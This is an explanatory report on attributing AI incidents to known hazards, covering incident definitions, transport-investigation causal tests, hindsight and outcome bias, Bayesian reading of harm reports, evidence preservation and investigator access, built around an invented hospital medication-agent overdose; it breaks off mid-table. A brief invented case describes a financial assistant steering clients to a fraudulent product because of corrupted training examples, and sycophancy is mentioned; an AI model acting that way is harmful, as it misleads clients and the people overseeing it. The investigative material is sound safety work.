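# Attributing AI incidents to known hazards: evidence, investigation methods and causal standards

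## Three questions to keep apart after an AI incident

Attributing an AI incident means working out what part, if any, a flaw in an AI system played in an event that hurt someone or nearly did. Developers do this for their own products, and regulators, courts and independent investigators do it when people need an answer from someone other than the developer. Most of the methods come from older fields, especially transport accident investigation and product safety. Investigators have to answer three questions about each suspected flaw: did it exist, did anyone know of it, and did it contribute to this event?

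In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) to turn doctors' handwritten notes into medication orders. A note calls for 5.0 mg of a blood thinner. The patient receives 50 mg, bleeds, and spends a week in intensive care. By the next morning, people at the hospital are saying that the system caused harm, that it was therefore dangerous, and that the vendor should therefore have known.

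Nobody has shown any of this yet. The agent may have produced the 50, or a nurse may have keyed it into the infusion pump. If the agent did produce it, one bad order is weak evidence of a standing flaw, since a smudge on the page might explain the error. Even a real flaw can do harm before anyone has had a chance to notice it. The same shortcut can also hide a flaw. If the nurse turns out to have made the slip, the hospital may decide that the agent is fine when it actually misreads decimal points every week.

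### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014) is an international guide for people who draft safety standards, and its definitions carry over well to AI. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so it can exist for years without causing any. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

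The guide also says that all products and systems include hazards. This makes an existence finding, a conclusion that a hazard was present at the time of the incident, less damning. Such a finding about the hospital's agent would be equally true of every infusion pump in the building, and it would not establish how large the risk was.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The paper's list of harms is longer than the one in Guide 51 and includes disrupted critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards, so "hazard"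 covers both a lasting flaw and a single event in which that flaw almost caused harm.

Other bodies define "incident" differently. Transport investigators commonly call an event with serious consequences an "accident" and use "incident" for one that only could have had them, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use for AI and finds no agreement on whether near misses count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes them, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened.

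Investigators do best to reserve "hazard" for the source of potential harm, as ISO and IEC do, because the source remains in service after the incident. "Incident" works better as a broad term for an event that involved an AI system and in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. The word "involved" is deliberately weak because the investigation has to find out whether the system led to the harm. Under the OECD wording, anyone who calls the overdose an AI incident has already asserted that it did.

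Labels in public trackers call for the same caution. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. When articles about the same event receive different labels, the event takes the most common one. This is a sensible way to follow the news, but it cannot produce a contribution finding, which is a conclusion that a hazard helped cause a particular incident or made it worse.

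### Why the model alone is rarely the hazard

Perset and Aranda add that AI hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, as well as interactions between AI systems, and are "not simply AI models in general". ISO/IEC similarly say that the hazards of any product vary with the user, the soundness of the controls and the surroundings.

How often a model's error leads to a wrong dose depends on how the hospital uses the model. Suppose three hospitals run the same model, which misreads the decimal point in 2 of every 1,000 handwritten notes. The first sends 500 orders a day from such notes straight to the pharmacy and gets about one wrong dose a day. The second sends the same number, but a pharmacist compares each order with the note and catches 95% of the errors, so about one gets through every twenty days. At the third, doctors type their notes, so this error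 never arises.

"The model misreads decimal points" is therefore an incomplete description. A usable one would be that the agent misreads decimal points in handwritten notes and has permission to send orders without a human check. The hospital could change either condition, and an investigator can check whether each was present on the day of the incident. If the vendor had patched the flaw a week earlier, it was no longer present, even if it was well documented.

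### Existence, then influence, then importance

The ATSB investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents to improve safety, and does not assign blame or liability. The procedure in its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) tests existence and contribution separately, in a fixed order. Investigators begin by listing possible "safety factors", the bureau's term for events or conditions that increase risk. The term is slightly broader than "hazard" because it includes a single decision by a pilot as well as a standing fault. Investigators then apply up to three tests to each factor.

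1. Existence: did the event occur, or was the condition there? If the evidence does not support this, the factor goes no further.
2. Influence: did it contribute to the accident, to the severity of the consequences, or to another factor that contributed? If it probably did, it becomes a contributing safety factor.
3. Importance: is it worth analysing further even though nobody can show that it had an influence this time? Investigators ask this only about factors that passed the existence test and failed the influence test.

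The importance test is unusual. Without it, investigators would tend to leave a hazard out of the report if they found that it hadn't caused the particular accident. The bureau's criteria include whether the factor has occurred before, how many operations it could affect, how severe it was and what controls would catch it. Investigators also consider whether it belongs to a new system or process, because new ones have less history of safe operation. This criterion will apply to many AI deployments. In the ATSB's later *Analysis checklists* (2020), the first question for a potential safety issue is whether its risk level is critical or significant.

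A hypothetical example in the 2008 document shows why influence needs its own test. An airline forbids take-off when the crosswind exceeds 20 knots. A crew takes off in a 25-knot crosswind, and the aircraft hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. If the crew had obeyed the rule, there would have been no collision. But the wind did not contribute to the collision, so the ATSB would not list the breach as a contributing factor. It would still treat the breach as a safety factor, because taking off in that wind increased risk.

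Suppose a hospital forbids an AI agent to process drug orders after 10 p.m., because few pharmacists are on duty then to check its reading of the notes. One night staff let it run until 11. It processes a patient's order correctly, but the manufacturer has mislabelled the vial, and the patient is injured. The pharmacy withdraws the batch by morning, so obeying the rule would have prevented the injury. But the rule was meant to catch misread notes, and the agent read them correctly. The hospital therefore has to deal with the breach and explain the injury separately.

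### Hazard and contribution as a grid

There are four combinations of whether a hazard existed and whether it contributed to the incident, but one is impossible because a hazard that didn't exist cannot have contributed. The table illustrates the other three with different versions of the overdose, where the suspected hazard is the agent's misreading of decimal points.

| | Contributed | Did not contribute |
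|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | The doctor wrote 5.0 mg. The agent ordered 50 mg and the patient received it. | The agent misreads some notes but read this one correctly. A nurse keyed 50 into the pump. |
| Hazard absent | Impossible. A flaw that was not there cannot have contributed. | The agent reads decimal points reliably. The doctor wrote 50 by mistake and the agent copied it. |

Each suspected hazard needs its own grid. If the doctor wrote 50 and the agent copied it, the misreading hazard is ruled out, but the investigator may notice that the agent had no upper limit on doses. A missing safeguard is a condition that existed, which is how the ATSB treats the absence of a procedure, so the missing limit can be present and can contribute.

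People also use "did not contribute" in two senses: the evidence rules a factor out, or there is too little evidence to tell. The ATSB now sorts its safety findings into "contributing factors" and "other factors that increased risk". In its current terminology, it warns that "other" often means only that there was too little evidence to conclude that the factor contributed. If the hospital kept no copy of the handwritten note, nobody can tell whether the agent misread it or copied it faithfully. The entry should then be "undetermined", which does not clear the vendor.

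In September 1999, a Boeing 747-400 overran the runway at Bangkok. The investigators concluded that weaknesses in the operator's risk assessment, and in its procedures and training for landing on water-affected runways, had contributed. They also found that the runway was not grooved, and that cabin crew had limited procedures and training for identifying and passing on information in an emergency. According to the ATSB, the investigators did not consider that either of these had contributed, but still identified both as safety issues. The ungrooved runway, for example, could still affect later landings.

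### Ranking by future risk

The ATSB ranks safety issues by the risk they pose to future operations, and does not consider a hazard more important just because it contributed to an accident. It also declines to rank contributing factors by how much each contributed.

Its method for estimating that risk, in the ATSB checklists, splits likelihood into exposure and the probability that any one exposure leads to the worst credible outcome. The hospital can do something similar, with a wrong order as the outcome. Suppose the overdose had instead happened because the agent confused two strengths of the same drug. If the hospital orders that drug ten times a year and the agent mixes up the strengths in one order out of a hundred, the fault produces one wrong order every ten years. Misread decimal points, which played no part in this injury, produce one a day. If the two errors are about equally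 dangerous, the hospital should fix the decimal-point error first, even though the news coverage will be about the two strengths.

In 2005 the human-factors specialist M. S. Young and colleagues objected that the Bangkok report gave too little weight to the captain's cancellation of a go-around (an aborted landing), which they regarded as the most critical event in the sequence. The ATSB replied that this was one of five crew actions that contributed to the accident. Investigators could trace the other four to conditions that might well recur, but they could not establish why the captain cancelled the go-around. The bureau also argues that choosing the "most important" cause is a value judgement. Parties with money or reputation at stake will push for whichever factor lies outside their own organisation, and favouring the factor closest in time to the accident would usually single out front-line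 staff.

The bureau seems to have the stronger argument when the aim is prevention. Someone who wants to understand the particular crash may still find its approach unsatisfying, and a court deciding whether to compensate the patient cannot substitute future risk for contribution. The bureau also still looks for contribution. It has no budget to audit a whole airline after every accident, so it searches along the paths that led to this one. It also observes, with some regret, that some organisations take a safety issue seriously only after someone has shown that it contributed to an accident.

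### Who knew

None of the three ATSB tests requires an investigator to establish who knew of a hazard. Elsewhere in the ATSB checklists, investigators are prompted to consider whether the organisation knew of problems with the risk controls before the occurrence. If it did, they look at how it assessed and communicated the risk. If it didn't, they look at how it tried to identify hazards. The answer can help them find weak management, which suits a body that does not assign blame. People who investigate AI incidents often have to go further, because a regulator, an insurer or an injured patient wants to know whether somebody ignored a warning.

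So an investigation needs a separate finding on who knew of the hazard, how specifically, and since when. A known hazard is one that a named party had identified before the incident, or had the evidence to identify. Investigators must first establish that the hazard existed, but after that, whether it was known and whether it contributed are independent questions. The vendor may have known about the decimal points even though the incident happened because the nurse mis-keyed the pump. The agent may also injure someone through a fault no one had seen before. Any suspected hazard therefore has five possible results. Either it was absent, or it was present and fits one of the four combinations of known or unknown and contributing or not.

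The answer also differs from party to party. Suppose the vendor measured the error rate in March, at 2 in 1,000, and in May sent the hospital a release note that mentioned "occasional transcription errors". The vendor knew of the hazard in detail from March, while the hospital had only a vague warning from May that didn't mention tenfold doses. Suppose also that over the next six weeks the hospital's pharmacists corrected eleven tenfold doses by hand, each time assuming the error was a one-off. From that point the hospital had the evidence to identify the hazard, whether or not anyone there had added up the corrections.

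## What a bad outcome can and cannot show

Anyone who reviews the overdose already knows that the patient bled, and this knowledge can distort the review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, so a reviewer may think that the eleven corrected orders plainly pointed to an overdose. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision or a system by how things turned out instead of by what people knew beforehand, so a reviewer may agree that the risk looked small at the time and still rate the hospital lower because the patient was hurt. But the injury is also evidence about the agent, so ignoring it entirely would be a mistake too.

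### How knowing the result changes the estimate

Fischhoff reported the best-known experiment on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying how the war ended, with different students told of a British victory, a Gurkha victory or one of two kinds of stalemate. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four results had been, given the account.

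Students who read the account in English without being told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who were told a result rated it more likely than people who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Most of the reported results were false, and people rated those more likely too.

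The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. One group that read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while a group that read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. This may be the more troublesome finding for an incident investigator, because knowing the outcome affects which log entries and emails look worth keeping.

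In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff told people the result and asked how likely they would have thought it was without knowing it, and how likely other people who didn't know it had thought it was. They overestimated both. A reviewer makes a similar estimate about other people when writing a finding on what the vendor knew.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the follow-up experiments with 890 people and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. But the older literature is large. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review,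 cites one meta-analysis of 95 studies and another of 122, which concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The effect is probably real, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it always occurs or has a fixed size.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment that is closer to an incident review. In it, 76 Stanford students considered a city with a new drawbridge. Boats did not use the river in winter, so the bridge needed no operator for traffic, but ice or loose boats might jam under it and flood the banks. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator made sense if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

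One group heard the evidence in a planning meeting set before any flood. Two other groups heard essentially the same testimony in a mock trial, set after a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told the trial groups to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. In the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. In the trials, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring one.

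In one of the two trials, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to think of other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference, as 56.0% of the students held the city liable with the warning and 57.7% did without it.

The study has weaknesses, some of which Kamin and Rachlinski point out. People are more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. The students decided alone, while a jury deliberates. The students may also have decided on liability first and then picked a probability above 10% to match. Still, the hospital's reviewers face much the same task if they ask in August whether the hospital should have paid in May for a pharmacist to check every order. Telling them to disregard the overdose probably won't help much.

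### Good decisions that end badly

Outcome bias can appear even when nobody disputes the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described 15 medical decisions to 20 undergraduates and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

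Across seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version an average of 0.70 points higher than the unsuccessful one. They gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, but when the ratings differed, the successful version usually got the higher one. The students knew the death rate in advance, so a changed estimate of the risk cannot easily explain the gap. The students Baron and Hershey asked also thought they should not take the outcome into account.

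The sample was only twenty students, but this result has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and a plan registered in advance. They no longer had each person rate both versions, and again found that people rated decisions higher when they turned out well. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the replication as a success.

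Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. In a 2023 experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in short case descriptions. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome for the patient. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

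### Near misses that look like safety

The bias also leads people to overrate decisions that turn out well, even by luck. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people evaluate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped a serious problem only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

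The hospital's eleven corrected orders show that tenfold doses keep arriving. They don't show that the safeguard is reliable, though the hospital could easily read them that way. A pharmacist who catches 95% of errors will catch eleven in a row 57% of the time (0.95¹¹), so the run is no reason to expect a catch rate above 95% in future. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses because they reveal recurring hazards, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

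### Language models as reviewers

Organisations already use language models to grade other systems' work, and could use them to read incident files. It isn't clear whether the models share these human biases. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models short descriptions of everyday situations and asked how likely particular outcomes were. In separate calls, Jhang revealed an outcome and told the model to ignore it.

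The second set of estimates was slightly lower than the first in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas hindsight bias would have raised it. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside than with it. The models may have been overcorrecting, though Jhang does not identify a cause. Everyday events from a public dataset also differ greatly from an incident file. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

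Incident files also contain other people's verdicts, such as a severity rating or an earlier reviewer's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores sway models that act as judges. An explicit warning did not reduce the effect in the one combination of model and task where it was tried. Anyone using a model to review the overdose should therefore leave such verdicts out of the file, which is easier than correcting for them afterwards.

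### How much one harm should change a reviewer's mind

The overdose is still relevant. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of an exploding toaster. The explosion is some evidence that the toaster was dangerous, because a dangerous toaster is more likely to explode than a safe one. Fischhoff also accepts that people can legitimately learn from a result. Someone who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, may reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another Gurkha victory.

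Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The reviewer needs a prior, which is the probability that the hazard exists before taking the outcome into account. The reviewer also needs to know how probable the outcome would be if the hazard existed, and how probable it would be otherwise. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The rule is then:

odds after the outcome = odds before it × likelihood ratio

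Suppose that one in ten agents of this type has a hazard like the one the reviewer suspects. A deployment is one ward's use of the agent for a month. Harm occurs in 5 of every 1,000 deployments with the hazard and in 1 of every 1,000 without it, since patients also get wrong doses for other reasons. The reviewer picks one deployment in advance and watches it, and it ends in harm.

Among 10,000 different agents, each deployed once, 1,000 would have the hazard, and 5 of those would do harm. Of the 9,000 without it, 9 would also do harm. The hazard is therefore present in 5 of the 14 harmful deployments, or about 36%. In odds, the reviewer starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 5 to get 5 to 9. The probability has risen a lot from 10%, but the hazard is still more likely to be absent than present.

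More often, though, the same version of an agent runs in many places, and reviewers hear about the one that went wrong rather than picking a deployment in advance. Suppose the agent runs in 1,000 deployments, and the reviewer learns only that at least one ended in harm. If the agent has the hazard, the chance of this is 99.3%. Without the hazard, it is still 63%, because 1,000 deployments with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm produce one harm on average. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6, which raises the probability of the hazard from 10% to 15%.

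An exact count is far more informative. When the average number of harms is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* harms is well approximated by the Poisson formula, *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The average is 5 harms with the hazard and 1 without it, so the chance of exactly five harms is 17.5% with the hazard and 0.3% without it. Five harms are therefore about 57 times as likely with the hazard, which raises the reviewer's probability that the hazard was present from 10% to 86%.

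| What the reviewer learns | Chance with the hazard | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hazard (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in one deployment chosen in advance | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 36% |
| At least one harm in 1,000 deployments | 99.3% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Exactly one harm in 1,000 deployments | 3.4% | 37% | 0.09 | 1% |
| Exactly five harms in 1,000 deployments | 17.5% | 0.3% | 57 | 86% |
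| No harm in one deployment chosen in advance | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.996 | just under 10% |

In the row for exactly one harm, the hazard becomes less likely despite the injury, because about five harms would be expected if the hazard were present, and the reviewer now knows that the other 999 deployments ended without harm. The same overdose can therefore leave the reviewer's probability that the hazard is present at 36%, 15% or 1%, depending on what the reviewer knows about the other deployments.

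A near miss can be stronger evidence of a hazard than an injury. Suppose pharmacists have to correct a tenfold dose in 50 of 1,000 deployments if the agent has the hazard, and in 5 of 1,000 if it doesn't. One correction in a deployment chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the reviewer's probability that the agent has the hazard from 10% to 53%.

These figures depend on the assumed rates, and for a new system nobody may know the true ones. *Hindsight Evidence* recommends Bayes' rule mainly as a guide to thinking, since courts seldom have measured frequencies either. A reviewer can at least try other values. If the hazard only doubles the harm rate, an injury in a deployment chosen in advance raises the probability that the hazard is present from 10% to 18%. The Poisson formula also treats the harms as independent. If all five happened on the same night because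 of one network failure, they are much weaker evidence.

The outcome needs more careful handling in a knowledge finding. In another example from *Hindsight Evidence*, 100 of 200 decisions are bad. Three quarters of the bad decisions and one quarter of the good ones end badly. If we know only that a decision ended badly, there is a 75% chance that it was a bad one. But a bad outcome counts against someone's estimate of a risk only if it suggests both that the estimate was wrong and that a careful person would have made a better one.

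Baron and Hershey add that the outcome is fair evidence about a decision when it reveals something about what the decision-maker knew. This evidence is stronger when decision-makers have reasons to hide what they knew. Once a reviewer has the vendor's test results and the hospital's pharmacy records, and has good reason to think they are complete, the overdose provides no further evidence about whether either party acted sensibly.

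### Why news-based databases can't supply the numbers

A reviewer can use an outcome as evidence when they know how many deployments there were and how the harmful cases came to light. A database built from news stories normally includes neither. Journalists write about harm, so the database omits deployments in which nothing happened.

Suppose a database holds five reports of overdoses involving the hospital's agent. Assume for the moment that every harm gets reported, and that the probability of the hazard again starts at 10%. If there were 500 deployments, the five reports raise that probability to 98%. With 1,000 deployments, they raise it to 86%. With 2,000, it stays at about 10%, so the reports are almost no evidence either way. With 5,000, it falls below one in a million, because a hazardous agent would have produced about 25 overdoses.

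The calculation so far assumes that every harm gets reported, but the probability of the hazard depends on the reporting rate. If newspapers report one overdose in ten, five reports from 10,000 deployments again give 86%, but if they report every overdose, the same five reports all but rule the hazard out. The reporting rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because newspapers are more likely to cover an overdose if it involves a vendor already in the news.

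In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed five incidents. Two concerned police officers who had used the same company's licence-plate readers to track partners or a spouse, and one of those two was based on a news story from October 2022. Someone who counted entries by the date they were added would see a small cluster in September 2026, partly because somebody had added an old case. Another of the five concerned an AI scribe that wrongly recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. To draw a conclusion about the scribe, a reviewer would need to know how many appointments it had transcribed and how many similar errors patients never noticed.

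Sidhu and colleagues describe further sources of unevenness. The database accepts submissions from the public and has a leaderboard to encourage them, so its totals depend partly on how hard volunteers work. There is also no settled rule on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. With 1,000 deployments and every harm reported, counting five overdoses as one incident would lower the reviewer's estimate in the worked example from 86% to 1%.

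One well-documented case in an incident database is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. Investigators can also use these databases to find possible causes to consider. But the databases can't support an estimate of how often a system fails, and having more entries doesn't show that one vendor's system is more dangerous than another's.

### Harms that could hardly happen otherwise

Some bad outcomes show that something is wrong even if nobody has calculated an error rate. Suppose the agent orders the same tenfold dose for 400 patients within a minute. No nurse could type that fast, so something is clearly wrong with the hospital's systems. Some legal rules let courts infer a defect from an accident on similar grounds.

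Bayes' rule supports this objection because such an event is very unlikely without a hazard. If the harm rate is still 5 in 1,000 with the hazard but one in a million without it, even the vague report that at least one of 1,000 deployments ended in this kind of harm raises the probability of the hazard from 10% to 99%. But if the report could have come from any of ten million deployments, about ten such harms would be expected without the hazard, and the probability stays at 10%. The objection therefore holds when far fewer than one such harm would be expected without the hazard, counting every deployment from which the report could have come.

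The reviewer also has to specify which hazard the harm is evidence of. The 400 orders are strong evidence of some hazard, but a fault in the ordering software or an intruder with a stolen password would explain them better than misread decimal points, which affect one handwritten note at a time. A claim that the harm would be rare without the hazard has to account for every other explanation, including other hazards. Failing to think of another cause is weak support for that claim, especially with a new kind of system.

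Finally, specific details can make an ordinary harm seem to have only one possible explanation. A 50 mg dose given at 3.12 a.m. to a 61-year-old on a particular ward is very improbable, but it is about equally improbable whether the agent misread the note or the nurse mis-keyed the pump, so these details cancel out of the likelihood ratio. A detail helps decide between explanations only if it is more probable under one than under another, as the speed of the 400 orders is.

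### Checks a reviewer can use

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. The judge's warning failed in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment. They also cite earlier studies in which researchers tried to reduce the bias by alerting people to it, urging them to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers, all without success.

Hiding the outcome from the people who judge the prior risk has better support. The students in the planning meeting were in effect outcome-blind reviewers, and 24% of them wanted the precaution, compared with 57% of those who knew about the flood. The trainees' supervisors gave ratings that differed by a point out of ten depending on which ending they read. These were simulations, so the benefit in a real investigation could be smaller.

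The hospital could send an outside pharmacist only the documents that existed before the overdose, such as the vendor's release note and the records of the eleven corrections. The pharmacist would estimate the chance of a serious overdose in the coming year and say whether a check on every order would be worth its cost. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for courts, in which jurors would judge negligence before learning the outcome. They note that jurors would still know that some accident must have happened. The hospital can avoid this problem by including files on other systems that have had no incident.

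Deleting the sentence about the injury may not be enough. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared case descriptions written after a hospital stay with ones rebuilt from what was on record when the patient arrived. Language models found the right diagnosis much more easily from the later descriptions. The paper presents this gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, but the gap is still a good reason to give reviewers the original documents rather than a summary written after the overdose.

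Reviewers who already know the outcome can try to reduce hindsight bias by writing down how events might have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the studies where this helped, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, while the judge in their own study only asked students to think about them. Even in the studies where it helped, some bias remained. For the overdose, a reviewer might list the reasons someone in May could have had for expecting no injury, such as the vendor's mild wording and the pharmacists' record of catching errors.

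Blinding a language model is easier, because a fresh copy can read the file without the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made fairer decisions when they could consult a blinded copy of themselves. Its tests covered discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it is unclear whether the method works as well for hindsight bias.

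The reviewer should also write down the prior, the two harm rates and the number of deployments before reading about the patient's injuries, so that it is harder to adjust the numbers afterwards to fit the harm. The reviewer should note how the case came to light as well. The investigators who reconstruct the event need to know how it ended, so other people have to make the blind estimate, preferably before the investigators have written anything those people might read.

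## Reconstructing the incident and listing possible causes

Investigators start reconstructing an incident by preserving the evidence. They then check the first report against a primary source, build a timeline and list the possible causes, without yet accepting any of them. The order matters because some records disappear within seconds, and investigators who start from a mistaken news story may never list the right cause.

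### Preserving the evidence

Suppose the hospital's managers hear of the overdose at 7 a.m. The handwritten note will probably still be in the patient's file next month. But the full text that the agent received, including the vendor's instructions and whatever the software extracted from the note, may have disappeared as soon as the agent finished the order.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of AI evidence by how fast they disappear, so that investigators can collect the shortest-lived first. The memory of the chips that run the model disappears fastest, and investigators can rarely recover it unless someone set up recording beforehand. The text assembled for the model, the messages between the agent and other software, and the memory of the host computer come next. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved records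 last longer, although document stores keep changing. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data are the most stable.

This ranking implies that whoever suffers the harm will have trouble getting evidence. The hospital can get the short-lived evidence only if someone was already recording it, and the developer usually keeps the stable evidence, which often explains the most.

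*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what agent developers and the organisations that use agents should keep. The table applies this list to the overdose.

| Record | What to keep | What it could settle about the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of software around it, the model's written reasoning, and timestamps | Whether the model read "50" or other software dropped the decimal point afterwards |
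| Exact version | Model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes | Whether last week's update introduced the error |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions on the day | Whether the agent had instructions to guess when a note was unclear |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, instructions and errors, and its state before and after use | Whether the ordering software rejected "5.0" and the agent tried again |
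| Permissions | The accounts and credentials the agent had, and who granted them | Whether the agent could send an order without a pharmacist |

Keeping separate logs for each component is worth the effort because a hospital that has only the final order can't tell whether the model misread its input or the software that passed the order on formatted it incorrectly.

Developers don't keep all this for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A hospital might well want such an agreement, because a complete log of its agent's work would also contain patients' records. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. Incident reports would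 then contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, goes further and recommends that regulators specify what data the leading developers must preserve.

Investigators also have to show that nobody has changed the evidence since they collected it. For a fixed file, they can record everyone who handles it and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. A model that runs on a developer's servers is harder to preserve. The developer may update or withdraw it before the investigation, so a test in August might examine a different model from the one that wrote the order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents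 that produced it.

Even the version of the agent that made the mistake may not repeat it in testing. If the agent misreads a particular smudged note 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance of reading the note correctly five times in a row (0.7⁵). A few correct replays therefore don't rule out the agent as the source of the error.

### What different levels of access allow

How much an investigator can conclude depends heavily on their access to the AI system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with full ("white-box") access has the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer made it. One with partial ("grey-box") access has the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the model's internals. One with "black-box" access can only observe the system's inputs and outputs.

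In an invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and three investigators with different levels of access examine it. The model's provider has full access and reports with high confidence that corrupted training examples caused the behaviour. The firm, with partial access, reports with medium confidence that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. A regulator without internal access shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the material supplied to it. By then the provider has also updated the model.

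Partial access would help a lot in the hospital case. If the logs show that the agent received a note reading 5.0 and produced an order for 50, the error arose inside the agent. This would support a finding that the agent contributed, even if nobody could say why the model misread the number. A regulator with no access could send test notes to the current version and count the mistakes. That would be evidence of a hazard today, but the regulator would still need to show that the same version was running on the night of the overdose.

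More access to the model does not always produce a better answer, since a vendor with the weights but without the ward's logs could not say what happened that night. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often incomplete in practice, and they warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data give approximate indications rather than proof. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations.

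### Checking the report against its source

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents so that they could rebuild some of the incidents in experiments. They used AI agents to compare each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account, a security advisory or a statement from the victim.

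| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Not confirmed | 7 | 3% |

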